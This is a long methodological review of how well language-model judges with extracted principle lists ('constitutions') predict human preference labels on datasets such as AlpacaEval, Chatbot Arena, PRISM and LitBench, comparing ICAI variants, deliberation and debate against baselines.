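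Raters may also make the same mistakes. AlpacaEval's documentation warns that crowdworkers often favour style over factual accuracy. If several raters reward a polished but wrong answer, their agreement goes up, and a judge that has learned to favour polish can match more labels than one that identifies the correct answer. The ceiling applies to predicting the raters' labels, so a judge can score close to it without having good judgment.

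### Agreement on Chatbot Arena and PRISM

For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that describes the site, graduate students relabeled a random sample of contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students didn't know which model wrote which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each contest.

| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Visitor and expert 1 | Visitor and expert 2 | The two experts |
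|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that have no single right answer. They think visitors agreed less with the experts mainly because the visitors overlooked factual errors.

These rates are higher than AlpacaEval's, but the contests were lopsided. Against Llama-2-13B, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the time and the first expert did so 89% of the time. If the two had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed on about 75% of contests (ignoring ties), slightly more than the actual 73%. The 73% therefore shows that both usually preferred the stronger model, but it gives little evidence about whether they would agree on a close contest. Using it as a ceiling for Chatbot Arena as a whole would be risky.

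Agreement rates also depend on how ties are treated. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen judges give the same answer to a random question, which can be calculated with or without tied votes. On *VisionArena* (2024), a site similar to Chatbot Arena for questions about images, users and experts agreed 72% of the time without ties and 56% with them. Reconstruction accuracy allows only two labels, so it should be compared with agreement without ties, but dropping ties also removes many of the closest comparisons.

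Raters may agree more often when they have more information. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), which covers programming tasks, people can run both programs before voting. Two experts matched the original votes 80% and 86% of the time, and each other 83% of the time. PRISM's participants judged answers in their own conversations, so there is normally no second rating to calculate agreement from.

### Chance and length

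After swapping, a judge that guesses has an expected score of 50%, but it can score well above that by luck on a small test set. It has about a 1 in 40 chance of scoring above 59% on 128 comparisons, or above 55% on 400. A score clearly above those levels shows that the judge uses something correlated with the raters' choices, which could be as simple as length.

On AlpacaEval, always choosing the longer output matches the majority of three raters 62.2% of the time. A fourth human rater does only 3.5 percentage points better. A constitution that scores 62% may therefore be selecting longer answers indirectly, even if no principle mentions length, because principles that favor examples or complete instructions also tend to favor longer answers. If it clearly beats the length rule, it must contain some other information about the choices. Another useful check is its accuracy on comparisons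 where the rater preferred the shorter response, since the length rule gets all of these wrong.

The length rule has to count characters or words, because a written principle about length can't replace it. Findeis and colleagues' principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched the AlpacaEval raters in only 52% of its votes, probably because a longer answer isn't always an overly long one.

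### The same model without a constitution

Language models can already predict many human preferences without a constitution, so researchers need to test the same model on the same comparisons with and without one to measure what it adds. On ordinary AlpacaEval labels, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o did slightly better without the extracted constitution. They had expected little room for improvement because the model had probably already learned similar preferences in training.

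Clifford and colleagues' main results don't include this baseline, so they can show that one executor is more accurate than another, but not how much of the language-model judge's accuracy comes from the principles.

Ideally, only the constitution would differ between the two conditions, but Findeis and colleagues also changed the rest of the prompt. Without a constitution, they asked GPT-4o to rank the responses as people would for a leaderboard. With one, they told it to choose at random where no rule applied, which could account for some of the difference in accuracy.

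Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison for long documents, using criteria written for each task instead of extracted principles. The criteria raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 59% to 72% on one collection of research reports but lowered it from 46% to 39% on clinical systematic reviews. Written criteria can evidently make a capable model's predictions worse, and evaluators can detect this only if they also test the model without the criteria in the prompt.

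### Other constitutions and reversed labels

Beating the bare model doesn't show that the principles' content mattered, because any list of rules might make a model read more carefully. Henneking and Beger control for this with an irrelevant constitution about cats and dogs. A constitution extracted from other people's choices is a stricter control because its principles are plausible. If the raters' own constitution predicts their choices better than that one does, its principles probably contain something specific to those raters or their data.

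Findeis and colleagues tested the constitutions of two PRISM groups on 30 comparisons in which members of one group had preferred Mistral-7b's answer to another model's. That group's own constitution was 27 points more accurate than the other group's. But Mistral-7b had won all 30 comparisons, so a good description of its writing style would have been enough to predict the results. A better test would include comparisons in which the same people had rejected Mistral-7b's answers.

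Researchers can also reverse the principles, for example by replacing "more detailed" with "less detailed". If the verdicts follow the principles, accuracy should fall well below 50%. If accuracy hardly changes, the constitution has little effect on the verdicts.

Reversing the labels before extraction is a related test, because the model's usual preferences then conflict with the labels. GPT-4o's success on reversed AlpacaEval labels, mentioned earlier, shows that its constitutions changed its verdicts a lot, but not that it needed several separate principles. When Findeis and colleagues inverted GPT-4o's ordinary verdicts, the results matched 72% of the reversed labels, compared with 66% for verdicts made with the constitution. A one-sentence instruction to pick the worse answer might have worked as well as the whole list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may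 put the model into an "opposite persona" that also affects comparisons the principles don't cover.

### Deliberative prompting and trained reward models

With deliberative prompting, the model reasons through the considerations before choosing, but doesn't receive principles extracted from anyone's labels. This controls for the possibility that a constitution helps merely by getting the model to consider relevant qualities. Findeis and colleagues tested a similar baseline adapted from PopAlign, in which the model generates principles for each comparison and then applies them. On ordinary AlpacaEval labels, this baseline did about as well as the extracted constitution. If an extracted constitution does better, it probably contains information about these raters that the model couldn't infer from the two responses.

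Comparison with a reward model shows how much accuracy one gives up for principles that people can read. The reward model should be trained on the same data as the method that discovers the principles, but small datasets put it at a disadvantage. Findeis and colleagues fine-tuned PairRM, which has 400 million parameters, on only 55 AlpacaEval comparisons and used 10 more to decide when to stop. The constitution relied on GPT-4o, a far more capable model. Beating PairRM would therefore show that a constitution can make good use of a few dozen labels, but the result could easily be different with tens of thousands.

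## How accurately do these judges predict new choices?

On ordinary human labels, judges with extracted constitutions usually match 60% to 70% of new choices. A constitution can greatly improve a language model's accuracy when the labels contradict the model's own preferences, but there is little evidence that it helps when the labels mostly agree with them.

### Rules the researchers already knew

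Findeis and colleagues released their experiments in 2024, and a machine-learning conference published them in 2025. They began with the three synthetic datasets described earlier, each with ten comparisons for each of its three rules. GPT-3.5-Turbo extracted five principles and then judged the same 30 comparisons with and without them. The table gives averages over six runs:

| Rules behind the labels | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
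|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92.2% |
| False, useless and impolite answers | 0% | 84.4% |

In the second row, the model got all 30 comparisons right without a constitution, so adding one could only lower its accuracy, and it then got two or three wrong. In the third row, the model got every comparison wrong without a constitution, and adding one corrected most of them.

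The number of principles mattered. On the dataset of arbitrary tastes, one principle gave an accuracy of 52%, three gave 75%, five gave 87% and ten gave 90%. Three principles could in theory have covered all three rules, but with only three places on the list, a single duplicate leaves a rule out. (Findeis and colleagues describe the colour rule as green over blue. The constitution that matched 97% of the labels favours blue, so the labels probably did too.)

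These scores don't measure prediction, because the model was judging comparisons it had already used to write the principles.

### Ordinary and reversed labels

In each of six runs of the AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o extracted a constitution from 65 comparisons, and two models then applied it to 65 new ones. Findeis and colleagues later repeated the reversed-label version on the full dataset, with 324 comparisons for extraction and 324 for testing.

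| Labels | Test comparisons | Model | Without a constitution | With a constitution | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | GPT-4o | 72.6% | 68.5% | −4.1 |
| Ordinary | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.9% | 67.4% | +2.6 |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | +39.5 |
| Reversed | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | +3.6 |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-4o | 33.8% | 61.5% | +27.7 |
| Reversed | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45.8% | 54.2% | +8.4 |

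Simple arithmetic explains most of the contrast between GPT-4o's results on ordinary and reversed labels. Let $b$ be the model's accuracy without a constitution. If the constitution corrects a share $f$ of the wrong verdicts and spoils a share $g$ of the right ones, accuracy changes by

$$(1-b)f - bg$$

Suppose a constitution corrects 60% of a model's wrong verdicts but makes 20% of its right ones wrong. A model that starts at 27% accuracy gains 38 points, because it has many wrong verdicts to correct and few right ones to lose. With the same correction and error rates, a model that starts at 73% gains less than 2 points.

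Disagreement among the raters further limits the possible gain. By the earlier estimate, accuracy on these majority labels can reach at most about 83%, so GPT-4o could gain perhaps 10 points on the ordinary labels and 56 on the reversed ones. On the ordinary labels, Findeis and colleagues aimed only to match the model's usual accuracy with a constitution that people could read and edit.

They more or less succeeded. GPT-4o's loss of 4.1 points is fewer than three comparisons out of 65. But the much smaller PairRM did equally well on the ordinary labels, scoring 64.6% before fine-tuning and 69.2% after it. The constitution had an advantage only with reversed labels, where the fine-tuned PairRM scored 50% even in the large experiment.

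The large experiment better shows how well GPT-4o can follow contrary principles. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched 34% of the reversed labels in the large experiment and 27% in the small one, so the small test set probably contained unusually many comparisons on which GPT-4o agreed with the raters. That would have exaggerated the gain from adding a constitution.

On the small reversed dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy with a constitution also varied between runs, from 54% to 72%. When Findeis and colleagues took the constitution that had done best in training and repeated only the judging, accuracy stayed between 69% and 71%, so most of the variation probably came from which principles each run extracted. The same constitution raised Claude 3 Opus's accuracy from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 37% to 60%.

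Much of the accuracy came from checking the candidate principles against the labels. Findeis and colleagues also tried picking principles at random from the clusters, without testing or filtering them. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reversed labels fell from 66% to 41%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on the arbitrary tastes fell from 87% to 52%. The discoverer evidently generates many principles that sound reasonable but don't predict the choices.

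Reversed labels are an artificial test, since few real groups of raters consistently prefer worse answers. Raters who care about one particular quality are a more natural case. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 100 comparisons in which people had chosen the more helpful answer, and from another 100 in which people had chosen the less harmful one. GPT-4o-mini then judged 1,000 new comparisons of each kind, and for both kinds it predicted people's choices more accurately with the matching constitution than without one.

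This is better evidence that a constitution can predict choices beyond the data it came from. However, the standard prompts without a constitution ask for the generally better or preferred answer and don't mention harm. A one-line instruction to choose the less harmful answer might have produced much of the gain.

### Individual users and groups

Findeis and colleagues chose their two Chatbot Arena users because the users' preferences differed, and they chose the two PRISM groups for a similar reason. Group A consisted of people born in one region, who ranked the model Mistral-7b higher than other participants did. Group B consisted of people born in another region, who ranked Llama-2-7b lower. GPT-4o judged each set of choices with no constitution, with the constitution extracted from that set, and with the other user's or group's constitution:

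| Whose choices | Comparisons | No constitution | Own constitution | The other's constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 12 | 83.3% | 93.1% | 83.3% |
| User B | 9 | 88.9% | 94.4% | 79.6% |
| Group A | 30 | 58.3% | 77.2% | 50.0% |
| Group B | 80 | 57.1% | 61.5% | 37.9% |

None of these comparisons was new, and some of the users' principles would apply to few other comparisons. User A's best constitution had three principles, about avoiding anachronisms, leaving out unrelated remarks on how people perceive exercise, and giving context for the word "plagiarism". The discoverer had been prompted for rules tied to the topics of the samples. User B's constitutions look more useful for future choices, because the best, median and worst all included a principle against abrupt or incomplete endings, which could apply to any story this user requests.

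GPT-4o's accuracy rose 19 points on Group A's choices when it was given that group's constitution, but only 4 points on Group B's choices with Group B's constitution, from nearly the same starting accuracy. Group A's taste for concise answers is easier to describe in a few sentences than Group B's more varied preferences. The selection of the data also favored Group A, because its comparisons all had the same winner, Mistral-7b, while Group B's shared only a loser, Llama-2-7b. With Group A's constitution, GPT-4o picked Llama-2-7b's answer in 62% of Group B's comparisons, which suggests that Llama's answers were often more concise.

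### Six models on three datasets

Clifford and colleagues tested prediction on a larger scale in 2026. They used AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, and six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. In each of the 18 runs, one model proposed the principles, voted on them, and gave the verdicts for the language-model judge. ICAI started with 400 candidates per dataset, and the greedy program picked 30 principles for each constitution. The table gives the mean accuracy with 95% intervals:

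| Executor | ICAI, training | ICAI, test | ICAI+, training | ICAI+, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 66.4 ± 1.6% | 64.5 ± 2.0% | 67.2 ± 1.7% | 65.5 ± 2.1% |
| Majority vote | 69.5 ± 1.8% | 60.7 ± 1.9% | 70.2 ± 1.8% | 64.6 ± 2.6% |
| Priority vote | 65.2 ± 2.1% | 60.1 ± 2.0% | 67.6 ± 1.9% | 62.5 ± 2.2% |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 68.8 ± 2.5% | 61.3 ± 2.2% | 70.4 ± 1.7% | 64.6 ± 2.1% |
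| Single decision tree | 63.2 ± 2.8% | 58.0 ± 3.0% | 67.2 ± 2.1% | 62.3 ± 2.1% |

(The abstract gives 66% for the transparent executors and 67% for the language model with refined principles, about a point higher than these results.)

With ICAI principles, the language-model judge was clearly the best of the five on new comparisons. It beat majority vote in 17 of the 18 runs and tied in the other. With ICAI+ principles, it won only 11, and its average lead fell to about one point. Single trees did worse with both sets of principles, partly because a small tree can't count many votes.

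That last point of difference comes entirely from GPT-5.4-nano, which Clifford and colleagues call the weakest of the six models. Without its three runs, the language-model judge and majority vote both average about 66% with ICAI+ principles. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 63% when it read the whole constitution and gave one verdict, but a majority of its separate votes matched the rater only 57% of the time. Perhaps it can pick the better answer overall but applies 30 detailed principles poorly.

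### Why accuracy fell on new comparisons

Every executor did worse on the test comparisons than in training. The language-model judge lost about 2 points with either set of principles, whereas majority vote lost 9 with ICAI principles and 6 with ICAI+ principles.

Majority vote lost more accuracy on new choices than the language model did because the greedy program had chosen principles that raised majority vote's training score, not the language model's. The boosted trees could fit the training labels even more closely. In one run on PRISM, using DeepSeek's votes on ICAI principles, the trees matched 80.4% of the training labels and 64.5% of the test labels.

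ICAI+ reduced the loss for majority vote, probably because its broader principles were backed by more votes and so were less likely to have succeeded by chance. But the greedy program also chose from only 50 candidates, compared with 100 for ICAI, so it was less likely to pick ones that had done well by chance. The refined wording may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

Chance can also raise scores on small test sets. DeepSeek's ICAI+ votes, combined by majority, gave the highest test score in the study, 75.0% on AlpacaEval. The same judge had scored 72.5% on the training comparisons that the program used to choose its principles. The test set had only 128 comparisons, so the margin of error on the test score is between 7 and 8 points either way.

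### Differences between the datasets

The averages conceal large differences between datasets. The next table gives the mean test accuracy over the six models:

| Dataset | Language model, ICAI | Language model, ICAI+ | Majority vote, ICAI | Majority vote, ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 64.9% | 68.0% | 61.3% | 67.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | 60.5% | 60.6% | 57.2% | 60.2% |
| PRISM | 68.2% | 67.8% | 63.5% | 66.6% |

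Chatbot Arena was the hardest to predict for both executors. On AlpacaEval, majority vote with ICAI principles did no better than always picking the longer answer, which matches about 62% of the majority labels. Both executors beat that baseline by 5 or 6 points with ICAI+ principles, so the refined constitutions probably contain some information about the raters beyond a preference for longer answers.

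With ICAI+, the language-model judge's accuracy rose by 3 points on AlpacaEval, the smallest test set, hardly changed on Chatbot Arena and fell slightly on PRISM. The average gain over all 18 runs was 1.0 point. Comparing each run with its counterpart gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the true average gain could be zero. Majority vote improved on all three datasets and in 16 of the 18 runs, by an average of 4 points.

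### Better principles, almost the same verdicts

The refined principles were better by the usual measures. Averaged over all runs, coverage on the test comparisons rose from 17% to 50%, and principle accuracy rose from 60% to 62%. (Some coverage figures in the detailed results seem to be listed under the wrong models, but this shouldn't affect the averages.) On Chatbot Arena, coverage rose from 16% to 54% and principle accuracy from 56% to 64%, but the language-model judge gained less than a quarter of a point.

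Clifford and colleagues conclude that once a constitution's principles reach a basic standard, their coverage and accuracy are poor guides to how well the whole constitution will predict choices. Principles can repeat one another, or apply widely but be so vague that the judge has to decide what they mean. They may also apply mostly to the easier comparisons, where one answer is plainly more detailed or more correct. Several principles will then be right about the same easy comparisons, and none will help with the difficult ones.

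Another possibility is that the language-model judge never depended much on the list of principles. If it was using its own judgment where the principles fell short, replacing a poor principle with a better one may not change its verdict. Majority vote uses only the principles, which would explain why it gained four times as much from the same change. If so, a good score for the language-model judge is weak evidence that its constitution describes the raters well.

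Clifford and colleagues didn't run a judge without a constitution, which would have tested this explanation directly. The nearest substitute is the large AlpacaEval experiment by Findeis and colleagues. In that experiment, GPT-4o without a constitution matched 34% of the reversed labels, so it would have matched about 66% of the ordinary ones. In the 2026 study, GPT-4o scored 64.1% on AlpacaEval with ICAI principles and 68.0% with ICAI+ principles. The test comparisons and prompts differed, and the margins of error are about 8 points, but these figures give no evidence that the constitution made GPT-4o more accurate.

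### How many principles are enough?

Clifford and colleagues chose 30 principles after testing majority vote with constitutions of different lengths. With ICAI+ principles, accuracy improved only slightly beyond 20 to 30 principles, apart from the decline on Chatbot Arena mentioned earlier. Shorter constitutions gave erratic results for some models and datasets. ICAI+ was more accurate than ICAI at every length.

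The best number of principles for a majority vote may not be the best for a language model that reads the whole list. A language model can ignore weak principles that would hurt a majority vote, and it may need fewer principles. In the earlier AlpacaEval experiment, GPT-4o scored 68.5% with five principles extracted from 65 comparisons, about the same as the 68.0% it later scored with 30 refined principles and 520 training comparisons. The two test sets are too small and too different to show that the lengths are equally good, but there is no sign that the longer constitution improved accuracy much.

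### Results with newer models

No published study appears to have tested extracted constitutions with the strongest language models of 2026. The newest models in Clifford and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, are small. As language-model judges with ICAI+ principles, they averaged 66.0% and 62.7% accuracy over the three datasets, compared with 65.9% for GPT-4o and 67.9% for DeepSeek v3.1 Chat. Newer models were therefore not necessarily better judges, but these results are only weak evidence about much larger models.

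The closest available evidence comes from *PReMISE* (2026), which compares several ways of extracting evaluation criteria from preference data, including ICAI. On each of four datasets, each method derived its criteria from 1,000 comparisons and was tested on 3,000 others. The judges were DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. After reading the criteria, each judge either gave a verdict directly or first scored the criteria one by one. Every verdict was the majority of five attempts.

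The new method, PReMISE, had the highest average accuracy in four of the six combinations of judge and prompt. Two other methods, ICAI and Auto-Rubric, each came first in one. With Auto-Rubric's criteria, Qwen3-32B averaged 66% to 68%, DeepSeek-V3 68% to 69%, and Kimi K2.5, the largest model, just over 70%, a lead of only about two points. Choosing criteria by how well they predicted preferences, rather than by how often they came up, raised PReMISE's accuracy by 3.6 points. Findeis and colleagues also saw accuracy fall sharply when they stopped testing principles against the labels.

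More computation may not make up for poor criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges that have no criteria, judges that write their own for each prompt, and judges given criteria written by people. Judges were less accurate with their own criteria than with the human ones, and more computation before answering didn't close the gap. These criteria change with every prompt, so the result may not carry over to a fixed constitution. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the principles themselves through debate, including for creative tasks, where several competing criteria can influence a single choice.

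## Does deliberation predict preferences better than extracted principles?

An extracted constitution gives a judge the same list of principles for every comparison, whereas a model prompted to deliberate identifies what matters in each one. The deliberating model has no labels to learn from, so it has to estimate how much each consideration mattered to the raters.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a choice where deliberation might help. The stories were replies to a Reddit prompt for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In one, a woman draws back a velvet curtain, sings in an echoing hall and bows to thunderous applause, then pours out some shampoo and washes her hair. In the other, Satan wins his last fight with God and smears God's blood over the white walls of an asylum. The first story got more upvotes. A model that deliberates could notice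 that the shampoo explains the curtain and the echo, so the last line changes the meaning of everything before it. Few extracted principles would be that specific, and any that were would apply to very few pairs.

The same model could also cite the second story's higher stakes and more shocking final image. Both observations are true, but they favour the wrong story. Extra considerations improve a verdict only if they add separate information about the raters' choice. If three considerations each favour the right answer 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 65% of the time. If all three restate one impression, the majority is still right only 60% of the time, although the argument for it looks stronger.

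### Deliberating about verdicts or about principles

When a model deliberates about a new comparison, it has no label to show which of its reasons were irrelevant. But a model can also deliberate earlier, while extracting principles from old comparisons where the winning response is known. Its reasons then become candidate principles that ICAI can test on other labelled comparisons, and persuasive but irrelevant ones should fail.

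A model that knows the winner can nearly always think of reasons for it, and the more reasons it proposes, the more will pass testing by luck. Suppose each candidate principle gets ten votes, and a worthless one is right half the time. About 5.5% of worthless candidates will be right at least eight times, which is 22 out of 400, or 66 out of 1,200. A model that proposes three times as many principles therefore also needs more labels to test them on.

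When there are many comparisons to judge, deliberating during extraction takes less compute than deliberating before every verdict, because the model does it only once and the judge can reuse the finished constitution.

### Two datasets of creative work

*Democratic ICAI*, the main attempt to improve extraction through debate, uses two datasets of creative work, MuCE-Pref and LitBench. Their labels differ from the usual human choices between chatbot answers, so a good score on them has a different meaning.

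Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025) introduced MuCE-Pref in *Creative Preference Optimization*. They collected more than 200,000 human responses to psychologists' creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. Each response had creativity ratings from at least two people, and some had ratings from as many as 75. They dropped the least informative raters and combined the other ratings into a score from 10 to 50.

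Each comparison pairs two English responses to the same prompt and labels the higher-scoring one as preferred. The pairs use a margin of five points, because smaller differences are more likely to be noise. Excluding responses that scored below 20 and any on which the raters didn't fully agree left 42,058 comparisons across 13 tasks. Only 1,498 are between stories. The largest task, Consequences, has 10,865, and many others come from tasks that ask for hypotheses, experiments or research questions.

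Each label shows which response in a pair got the higher creativity rating. The raters never had to choose between the two, so the higher-rated response isn't necessarily the one they would have preferred. A judge might do well simply because its prompt asks which response is more creative.

Removing disagreements also makes the labels easier to predict. The researchers trained several models on these comparisons, and all matched more than 82% of the validation labels. People agree less when nobody filters the cases. In a later test, 15 people compared sentence completions for creativity, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.463 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). If both options were about equally popular, two raters agreed roughly 73% of the time.

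Ismayilzada and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may hide genuine disagreement. It keeps the responses whose creativity was least disputed, which is a drawback when testing a method designed to find competing considerations.

LitBench contains pairs of stories from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where people post stories in reply to a prompt and readers vote for the ones they like. The test set has 2,480 pairs, from 2023 onwards, and the training set has 43,827 older ones. Fein and colleagues required each story to have at least 10 upvotes and the two stories' upvotes to differ by at least 25%. They also required the more popular story to be the newer one, because an older story has had longer to collect votes. The more popular story was longer in 65% of these pairs, so they removed pairs until it was no more likely to be longer than shorter. Always picking the longer story,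 which does fairly well on AlpacaEval, would score about 50% on LitBench.

These precautions made a large difference. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% on the test set. One trained on about a million pairs without the length correction levelled off at 70% and usually picked the longer story.

A LitBench label combines the votes of many readers, some of whom may have read only one of the two stories. Combining votes should cancel out some individual carelessness, which is probably one reason accuracy can be higher here than on datasets where one person supplies each label. But it doesn't cancel out influences that many readers share. Fein and colleagues mention posting time and the writer's reputation as reasons for upvotes that have little to do with a story's quality.

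### Explaining before choosing

Fein and colleagues tested ten language models that had no training on LitBench. They told each model to explain its preference before giving it, and averaged the results over both orders of the stories. They wrote several prompts, including one that listed imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as criteria and another that simply asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they used the prompt that had done best on 500 comparisons from the training set.

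The table compares some of these models with judges trained on LitBench:

| Judge | Trained on LitBench? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, explanation first | No | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1, explanation first | No | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, explanation first | No | 73.1% |
| Linear model with 32 readable features | Yes | 61.2% |
| Generative judge, explanation first | Yes | 72% to 74% |
| Generative judge, verdict only | Yes | about 78% |
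| Bradley-Terry reward model | Yes | 78% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the ten untrained models. All ten explained themselves before answering, so we can't tell from their scores whether the explanations helped. Comparing similar models gives only a few hints, because the models differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 71.0%, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 70.0%. With 2,480 pairs, the margin of error is nearly two points, so this gap could easily be chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 70.0%, seven points more than GPT-4.1 mini but about the same as the full GPT-4.1.

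Fein and colleagues tested this more directly by training one version of their judge to answer only "A" or "B" and another to write a rationale first, imitating rationales by GPT-4.1. Writing the rationale lowered accuracy from about 78% to 72%, though larger models that wrote rationales reached 74%. They conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise when a model judges stories, even though it helps in mathematics and programming.

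GPT-4.1 may have been a poor teacher. It matched only 70% of the labels, and a judge that learns to reason like it may repeat many of its mistakes. Ye and colleagues had already found that imitating good judgments was not enough, and they got better results by contrasting correct judgments with incorrect ones. The LitBench result is therefore good evidence against imitated rationales in this setting, but weaker evidence against deliberation in general.

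Verdicts were about 15% more likely to be correct when their explanations discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations had almost no relation to accuracy. Discussing the plot may not have improved the verdicts, because when one plot in a pair is plainly better, the pair is easy to judge and a model is also more likely to mention the plot.

Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs themselves. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many losing stories felt dry. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or didn't make sense, but most didn't have these faults. A model asked to compare two stories will probably mention any bad grammar, because it is obvious and easy to defend as a reason. On this evidence, bad grammar would often predict the votes poorly.

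### Readable features of the same stories

The linear model in the table is the closest LitBench comes to a judge with an extracted constitution. Fein and colleagues used the sparse-autoencoder method of Movva and colleagues to find 32 ways in which the stories in a pair differ, had a language model describe them, and fitted a weight to each. Readers tended to favour detailed inner thoughts, stories that draw attention to their own storytelling, and witty dialogue, and to dislike long passages of world-building.

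The linear model was 61.2% accurate, much worse than the better untrained language models. This gap doesn't show whether deliberation predicts preferences better than principles, because Claude can read the stories while the linear model can only add up 32 numbers. A fairer test would give Claude the same 32 descriptions and check whether its accuracy rose above 73%.

Some of the descriptions would be hard to use as principles. The weight on a protagonist's detailed inner thoughts is positive (0.178), but the weight on first-person narration that stays with the narrator's own perspective is negative (−0.288), and each feature is active in about 27% of the pairs. A first-person story would naturally include inner thoughts, so both features can apply to the same story. The linear model can balance the two weights precisely, but a judge with two written rules would have to decide which one to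 follow.

The trained reward models' five-point lead over Claude shows that the labels contain information Claude missed when deliberating. Much of that information may be specific to Reddit. When Fein and colleagues tested their best reward model on other collections of writing, it scored 67% on one but only 47% to 54% on the other four. Several of those collections compare edited drafts, often of text by language models, so the task is quite different.

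In another test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model ranked them. Crowdworkers then compared the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked stories for each prompt, and preferred the highest-ranked one 56.4% of the time. Fein and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the model generalises to new stories. The result is above the 50% expected by chance, but the margin is small for a comparison between the top and bottom of 64 stories.

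### Debating in front of a judge

A single model that deliberates may produce reasons only for the answer it was already likely to choose. Debate is meant to prevent this by having other models argue for each side. In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (2024), two sets of advocates each defend one of two answers to a question. They are instructed to be persuasive rather than impartial, and to focus on accuracy, relevance, depth and clarity. A judge model scores each side's defence against a rubric, and a panel of jurors with different personas decides between the answers. The judge's scores can break a tie.

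Each response has an advocate to defend it, so the jurors should get considerations that a single model would have skipped. But the judge scores the quality of the defence rather than the response, so a weak story could beat a better one if its advocate argues more skilfully.

The usual argument for debate is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so a judge who hears both sides should be able to tell who is right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* points out that earlier experiments relied on questions with known answers. In a matter of taste, an advocate rarely needs to lie. The advocate for the asylum story can truthfully praise its final image, and the opponent can't refute that, only argue that readers would care more about the joke. The judge still has to predict whether they would.

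On subjective questions, the debaters may also be unequally matched. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* measured models' prior beliefs, let the models choose a side, and had them argue before a judge persona with conflicting beliefs. It found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. If the same holds for stories, the story that the debating model already likes will be defended more persuasively, and the debate could reinforce the model's own taste while appearing to have considered both sides.

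A debate also depends on whether the judge can recognise a good argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) studies debates over which of two opposing statements is correct, and its title gives the main result. In one arrangement, several model judges deliberate together, each with an assigned belief about the topic and sometimes a demographic profile. They may change their minds if the arguments are strong enough, but they must judge only from the assigned belief and the debate, not from general knowledge. This restriction could itself make it harder for a model to correct a false belief.

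These experiments test whether debate helps a judge abandon false beliefs, which is different from predicting preferences. A judge who decides after a debate that the asylum story is better may have a defensible opinion but has still failed to predict what Reddit readers preferred. The finding that debate helps little when the judge is too weak to evaluate it probably does apply to predicting preferences.

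### Turning a debate into principles

Kingslin and colleagues use debate earlier, while the principles are still being written. In ICAI, the discoverer explains each choice in a single pass, which they argue misses much of what goes into a complex decision. In their method, Democratic ICAI, several personas debate each comparison. The method draws principles from their competing rationales, and both language-model judges and decision trees use these principles to predict choices.

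Three invented personas can illustrate the idea using the shower story. One writes fiction and admires how the ending reinterprets the opening. Another reads for fun and likes the joke. The third prefers horror and defends the asylum story. The first two rationales suggest separate principles, one about endings and one about humour, whereas a single explanation might have mentioned only the twist. The third is also useful because it gives a reason that evidently didn't decide this comparison. A principle favouring the more shocking image would get this pair wrong, and testing it on other pairs would show whether it usually does.

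In the abstract they posted in June 2026, Kingslin and colleagues report that their method predicted preferences better on average across tasks on MuCE-Pref and LitBench than deliberative prompting or other principle-based methods did, but they give no figures. In the abstract on the workshop's website, they make the more modest claim that their method uncovers more nuanced preferences than ICAI alone, and they don't mention prediction accuracy or deliberative prompting.

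The comparison with other principle-based methods is a better test of whether debate helped than the comparison with deliberative prompting. Doing better than deliberative prompting might show only that the labels contained useful information, although even that would be some progress, since Findeis and colleagues' constitutions did no better than a similar baseline on ordinary AlpacaEval labels. The comparison with principle-based methods could still be unfair, because a debate produces more text and probably more candidate principles than a single explanation. Both methods should therefore get the same number of model calls and candidates.

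An average across tasks can also hide losses. A method that gained six points on each of ten MuCE-Pref tasks and lost ten points on each of the other three would raise the average by 2.3 points, and the three could include stories. If all 13 tasks count equally, small tasks can also have a disproportionate influence. One more correct verdict in Associations, which has only 21 comparisons, would then raise the average as much as 517 more in Consequences.

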